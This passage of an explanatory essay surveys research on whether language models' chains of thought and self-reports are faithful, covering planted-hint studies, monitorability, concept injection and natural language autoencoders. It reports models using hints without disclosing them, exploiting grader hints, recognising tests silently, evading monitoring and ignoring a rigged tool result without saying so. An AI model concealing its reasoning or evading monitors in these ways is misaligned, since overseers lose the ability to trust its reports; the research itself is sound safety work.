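A model also doesn't have to write down a step it can carry out internally. If the prompt adds "I think the coin is under the right-hand cup", the model can copy that answer directly, and the 500 lines it writes first may have no effect. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes experiments from 2023 in which Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes. The models could still reach the right answer, either because they didn't depend on the text or because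 they corrected the mistake without mentioning it. According to Young, the answer depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

### Planted hints

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues wrote prompts that biased GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 towards particular answers, for example by making (A) the right answer to every sample question. The models often gave the biased answer and wrote a step-by-step argument for it without mentioning the bias. Both models are now obsolete, and neither was a reasoning model.

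In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers asked reasoning models multiple-choice questions, then repeated each question with a hint that pointed to a different option. If a model switched to that option, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint. The six kinds of hint included a suggestion from the user and grading code that gave away the answer.

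Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. When further training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they exploited them more often but mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions. Hints changed 10,276 answers. A language model that acted as judge found that the reasoning disclosed the hint in 69.7 percent of these cases, ranging from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not consistently better. The kind of hint made a large difference:

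| What the hint claimed or contained | Influenced answers whose reasoning disclosed it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data tags that include an answer key | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from a restricted database | 79.4% |

The models disclosed the improper hints most often and were least likely to mention an expert's opinion or their own supposed earlier answer.

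The exact rates are unreliable. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's experiment, almost twice Anthropic's figure. Young's hints were more explicit, which may have made models more likely to mention them. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, couldn't reproduce Anthropic's figures for DeepSeek-R1 either, and found that the rate may depend heavily on which model judges the transcripts. Claude 3 Opus found far less disclosure than the newer Claude Opus 4.8 did in the same transcripts.

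Some answers also change by chance. If 30 out of 100 answers move to the hinted option and 3 move to each of the other two, about 3 of the 30 would probably have moved without the hint, and it would be unfair to expect the model to mention the hint in those cases. Anthropic's study corrected for this by assuming that chance changes spread evenly over the options. Redwood Research points out that this assumption fails when the hint is correct, because a model that tries a question again is more likely to choose the right answer.

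Despite these problems, the basic finding has held up. Anthropic had written in recent model reports that its newer models hardly followed hints any more, which would have made the test useless. Redwood Research tested 30 models, including ten from Anthropic, and all of them still followed hints, though less often when the hint was wrong. The models disclosed wrong hints more often than right ones, even after Redwood Research excluded questions that a model sometimes answered correctly without a hint. This may be because a model can support a right answer with a sound argument but has difficulty supporting a wrong answer without citing the hint.

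Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for it on standard questions, where contradictory answers can reveal it. Suppose a model answers yes both when asked whether the Loire is longer than the Rhône and when asked whether the Rhône is longer than the Loire. If it supports each answer with a different argument, the arguments probably didn't determine the answers. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

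The user may not see the chain of thought. Young searched the chains of thought and the final answers for words that referred to the hint, and found them in an average of about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young interprets this as systematic suppression, although a model may leave out the hint because the question asked only for an option. In either case, a person who reads only the answer gets a worse explanation than the one in the chain of thought.

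### Reading the reasoning of newer models

An incomplete chain of thought can still be useful. If a model writes that it plans to delete a test it can't pass, an engineer can stop it, even if the text omits other things. Monitorability is how well someone can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning. A model that mentions most hints but leaves out its one harmful plan would score well on disclosure but have poor monitorability.

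OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. It could sometimes evade monitoring when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI found no sign of hidden codes, and infers that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that require less reasoning. That fits the example of the cups, since a model can most easily omit steps that it doesn't need to write. Although Astra is harder to monitor, OpenAI found that it behaves better overall than GPT-5.6 Sol.

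Redwood Research found that the GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints unusually often and rarely mentioned them. However, OpenAI and several other companies now show outsiders only a summary of the reasoning, so the original reasoning may have mentioned hints that the summary left out.

A change in architecture could reduce the need for written reasoning. Fortune (2026) covered reports that Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers several times. If the 80-layer model ran its layers ten times per token, it would have 800 steps and could in principle follow all 500 swaps without writing anything. According to Fortune, several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying and extending the technique. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping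 chains of thought monitorable.

### Whether models can report their internal states

A hint is part of the prompt, so a model can mention it by rereading the text. To test whether a model can report on its own activations, a researcher has to know what those activations represent. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic met this requirement with a method called concept injection. He recorded the activations that a word such as "bread" produced in a Claude model and subtracted the average for other words to get a direction for that concept. He then added the direction to the model's activations in an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought.

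The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time, at the layer and injection strength that worked best. It almost never reported a concept when Lindsey had injected none. In the successful cases, it reported the injection before the concept had appeared in its text, so it could not have inferred the injection from seeing that it had started to write about bread, for example.

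In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also injected the matching concept into its earlier activations, it more often accepted the word as intended and made up a false reason for it. Whether the model accepted the word therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as on the text.

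Training can improve such reports. In 2025, Belinda Li and colleagues used established interpretability methods to generate tens of thousands of example explanations, then trained language models to produce similar ones. The models learned to describe what a feature represents, what would happen if certain activations were replaced, and which parts of the input had influenced an answer. They could also answer some new questions of these types. However, a model trained on the outputs of other methods also learns those methods' mistakes.

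Models generally explained themselves better than other models explained them, even when the others were more capable. Barez and colleagues call the idea behind this the privileged access hypothesis. They conclude that it, like the other main hypotheses in the field, holds in some settings and fails in others.

### Decoders that turn activations into text

Researchers can also train a separate language model to describe activations. One version, the activation oracle, answers questions about them. Researchers train it on conversations for which they already know the answers, for example because an instruction told the assistant to discuss quantum mechanics. The oracle receives an activation from the conversation instead of the text and learns to answer questions such as "What is the assistant talking about?"

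An oracle can guess an answer from clues in the question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewording a question could raise or lower its oracles' scores by 10 percent. In a test about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle confidently invented an explanation about memorable brand names.

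Their main proposal, the natural language autoencoder, needs neither questions nor known answers. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation h and writes a short text. The second, the reconstructor, receives only that text and produces ĥ, an estimate of the original activation. Training adjusts both copies to minimise the average of

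‖h − ĥ‖²

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average every time, and 1 is perfect. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This formula does not require the text to be true or even readable. When the researchers started training with plain copies of the model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, so they first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text. This starting point and a penalty for drifting away from it keep the text readable, but the explanations therefore begin as imitations of Claude's guesses. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's introduction for general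 readers, describes the method as turning Claude's thoughts into text, though the training does not ensure that it does this.

In the payment network, a false explanation can still give a perfect reconstruction. An order without an invoice and an invoice without an order both give the hidden activations (1, 0). If a verbalizer writes "an invoice without an order" for (1, 0), and the reconstructor turns that phrase back into (1, 0), the score is perfect, but the explanation is false whenever the payment has an order without an invoice. An unrelated word such as "banana" would score equally well if the verbalizer and reconstructor had both learned to use it for (1, 0).

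### How researchers check the decoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by shuffling the explanations, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text.

The researchers also tested whether editing an explanation could change what the model wrote. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme for "grab it", the verbalizer's text mentioned a rabbit before the model had written the line. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in that text to fit "mouse" instead, then ran both versions through the reconstructor. They used the difference between the two outputs as a direction to add to the model's activations. This worked about half the time, with the model ending the line with "mouse" or "house". A similar edit, from "reward" to "penalty",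 made the model less likely to give even numbers in a test whose prompt rewarded them. The second result is stronger evidence, because the edit didn't contain the words that the model went on to write.

In another test, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to do a calculation with a tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The autoencoder's text suggested that the model had already worked out the answer and relied on that instead of the tool's result. An attribution graph, produced by a different method, supported this account.

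The decoders can also reveal information that a model leaves out of its chain of thought. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 represented safety and ability tests as tests. The signs appeared in more than 5 percent of the transcripts for 10 of 16 tests, and in 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it might be in a test. As expected, the signs became more frequent when the researchers strengthened the corresponding direction inside the model and less frequent when they weakened it. But the percentages can't measure how sure the model was, since they depend on how many tokens the researchers sampled.

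### What the decoders invent

The explanations often contain false details. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than names and quotations, and that claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. They could check these claims against the text, but they had no such check for claims about the model's internal state, which are the kind an explanation facility most needs.

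In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a monitoring model used the autoencoder's explanations to compare a true account of an activation with eight others for each of 40 conversations. When the other accounts described different activations, the model favored the true one in all 320 comparisons. When they were fluent versions of the true account with one, two or four false claims, it favored the true one only 56 to 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. An explanation can therefore identify an activation perfectly and still be a poor guide to which claims about it are true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* makes this objection in its title. The problem follows from training that rewards any text that distinguishes one activation from another.

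More training may not solve the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, but Chen (*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, 2026) found that unsupported details increased as explanations became more useful for predicting what a model would do. Bazzani and Mossing (*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026) tested whether explanations could reveal that a hint had misled a model or that the model had made something up without saying so. Results on all their tests improved early in training, but longer training could make some worse. They reduced the number of false claims with extensions such as using activations from several layers and tokens.

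Chen proposes a training method, Flow-NLA, that rewards an explanation for predicting the whole range of activations that fit it, rather than a single best guess. Suppose one explanation fits activations of 0 and 2 equally often, while another fits an activation of 1 three quarters of the time and activations of −1 and 3 one eighth of the time each. In both cases the best single guess is 1, with an average squared error of 1, so training on single guesses can't distinguish the two explanations, although they describe different situations. In tests on three families of models, Flow-NLA kept the explanations useful while limiting the growth of invented details.

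These decoders may also be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention models with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes their behaviour. Such a model may be unable to name its trigger even when other methods can detect it in the activations, and a decoder built from the same model might have the same limitation.

### Explaining the decoder

The verbalizer is itself a language model with billions of weights. If it writes that Claude represented the user as a Russian speaker, explaining why it wrote that is as hard as explaining any other language model's output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it is a black box. They can't determine which part of an activation produced a particular phrase, and the verbalizer might infer something that the activation doesn't contain. A sparse autoencoder's features also need interpretation, but its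 arithmetic is much simpler and leaves less room for invention.

Researchers can test a decoder without understanding how it works, just as a doctor can trust a thermometer that has agreed with other thermometers many times. They can check what the decoder writes about activations whose contents they already know. These checks are less reassuring than the thermometer's, because a thermometer gives the same kind of reading every time, whereas a decoder can write a sentence that nobody has tested before. Success on rhymes and Korean history is therefore weak evidence for a decoder's account of why a model refused a loan.

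The better defence is that researchers can use the text as a lead and check it by other means. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a model to exploit known biases in the program that scored its answers, then had another language model investigate why the first behaved oddly. With a natural language autoencoder, the investigator could find the cause without seeing the training data, whereas sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

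This use is slow and takes a lot of compute. The verbalizer generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining every token of a 300-token answer would produce 150,000 tokens of text, much of it repetitive and some of it false. Researchers therefore have to choose which activations to explain.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. In one conversation, the verbalizer's text mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message. When researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They suspected that the training data contained questions translated into English with answers left in the original language, and they searched for such pairs and found them. The pairs would be equally good evidence for this explanation if the verbalizer's text had been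 a lucky guess.
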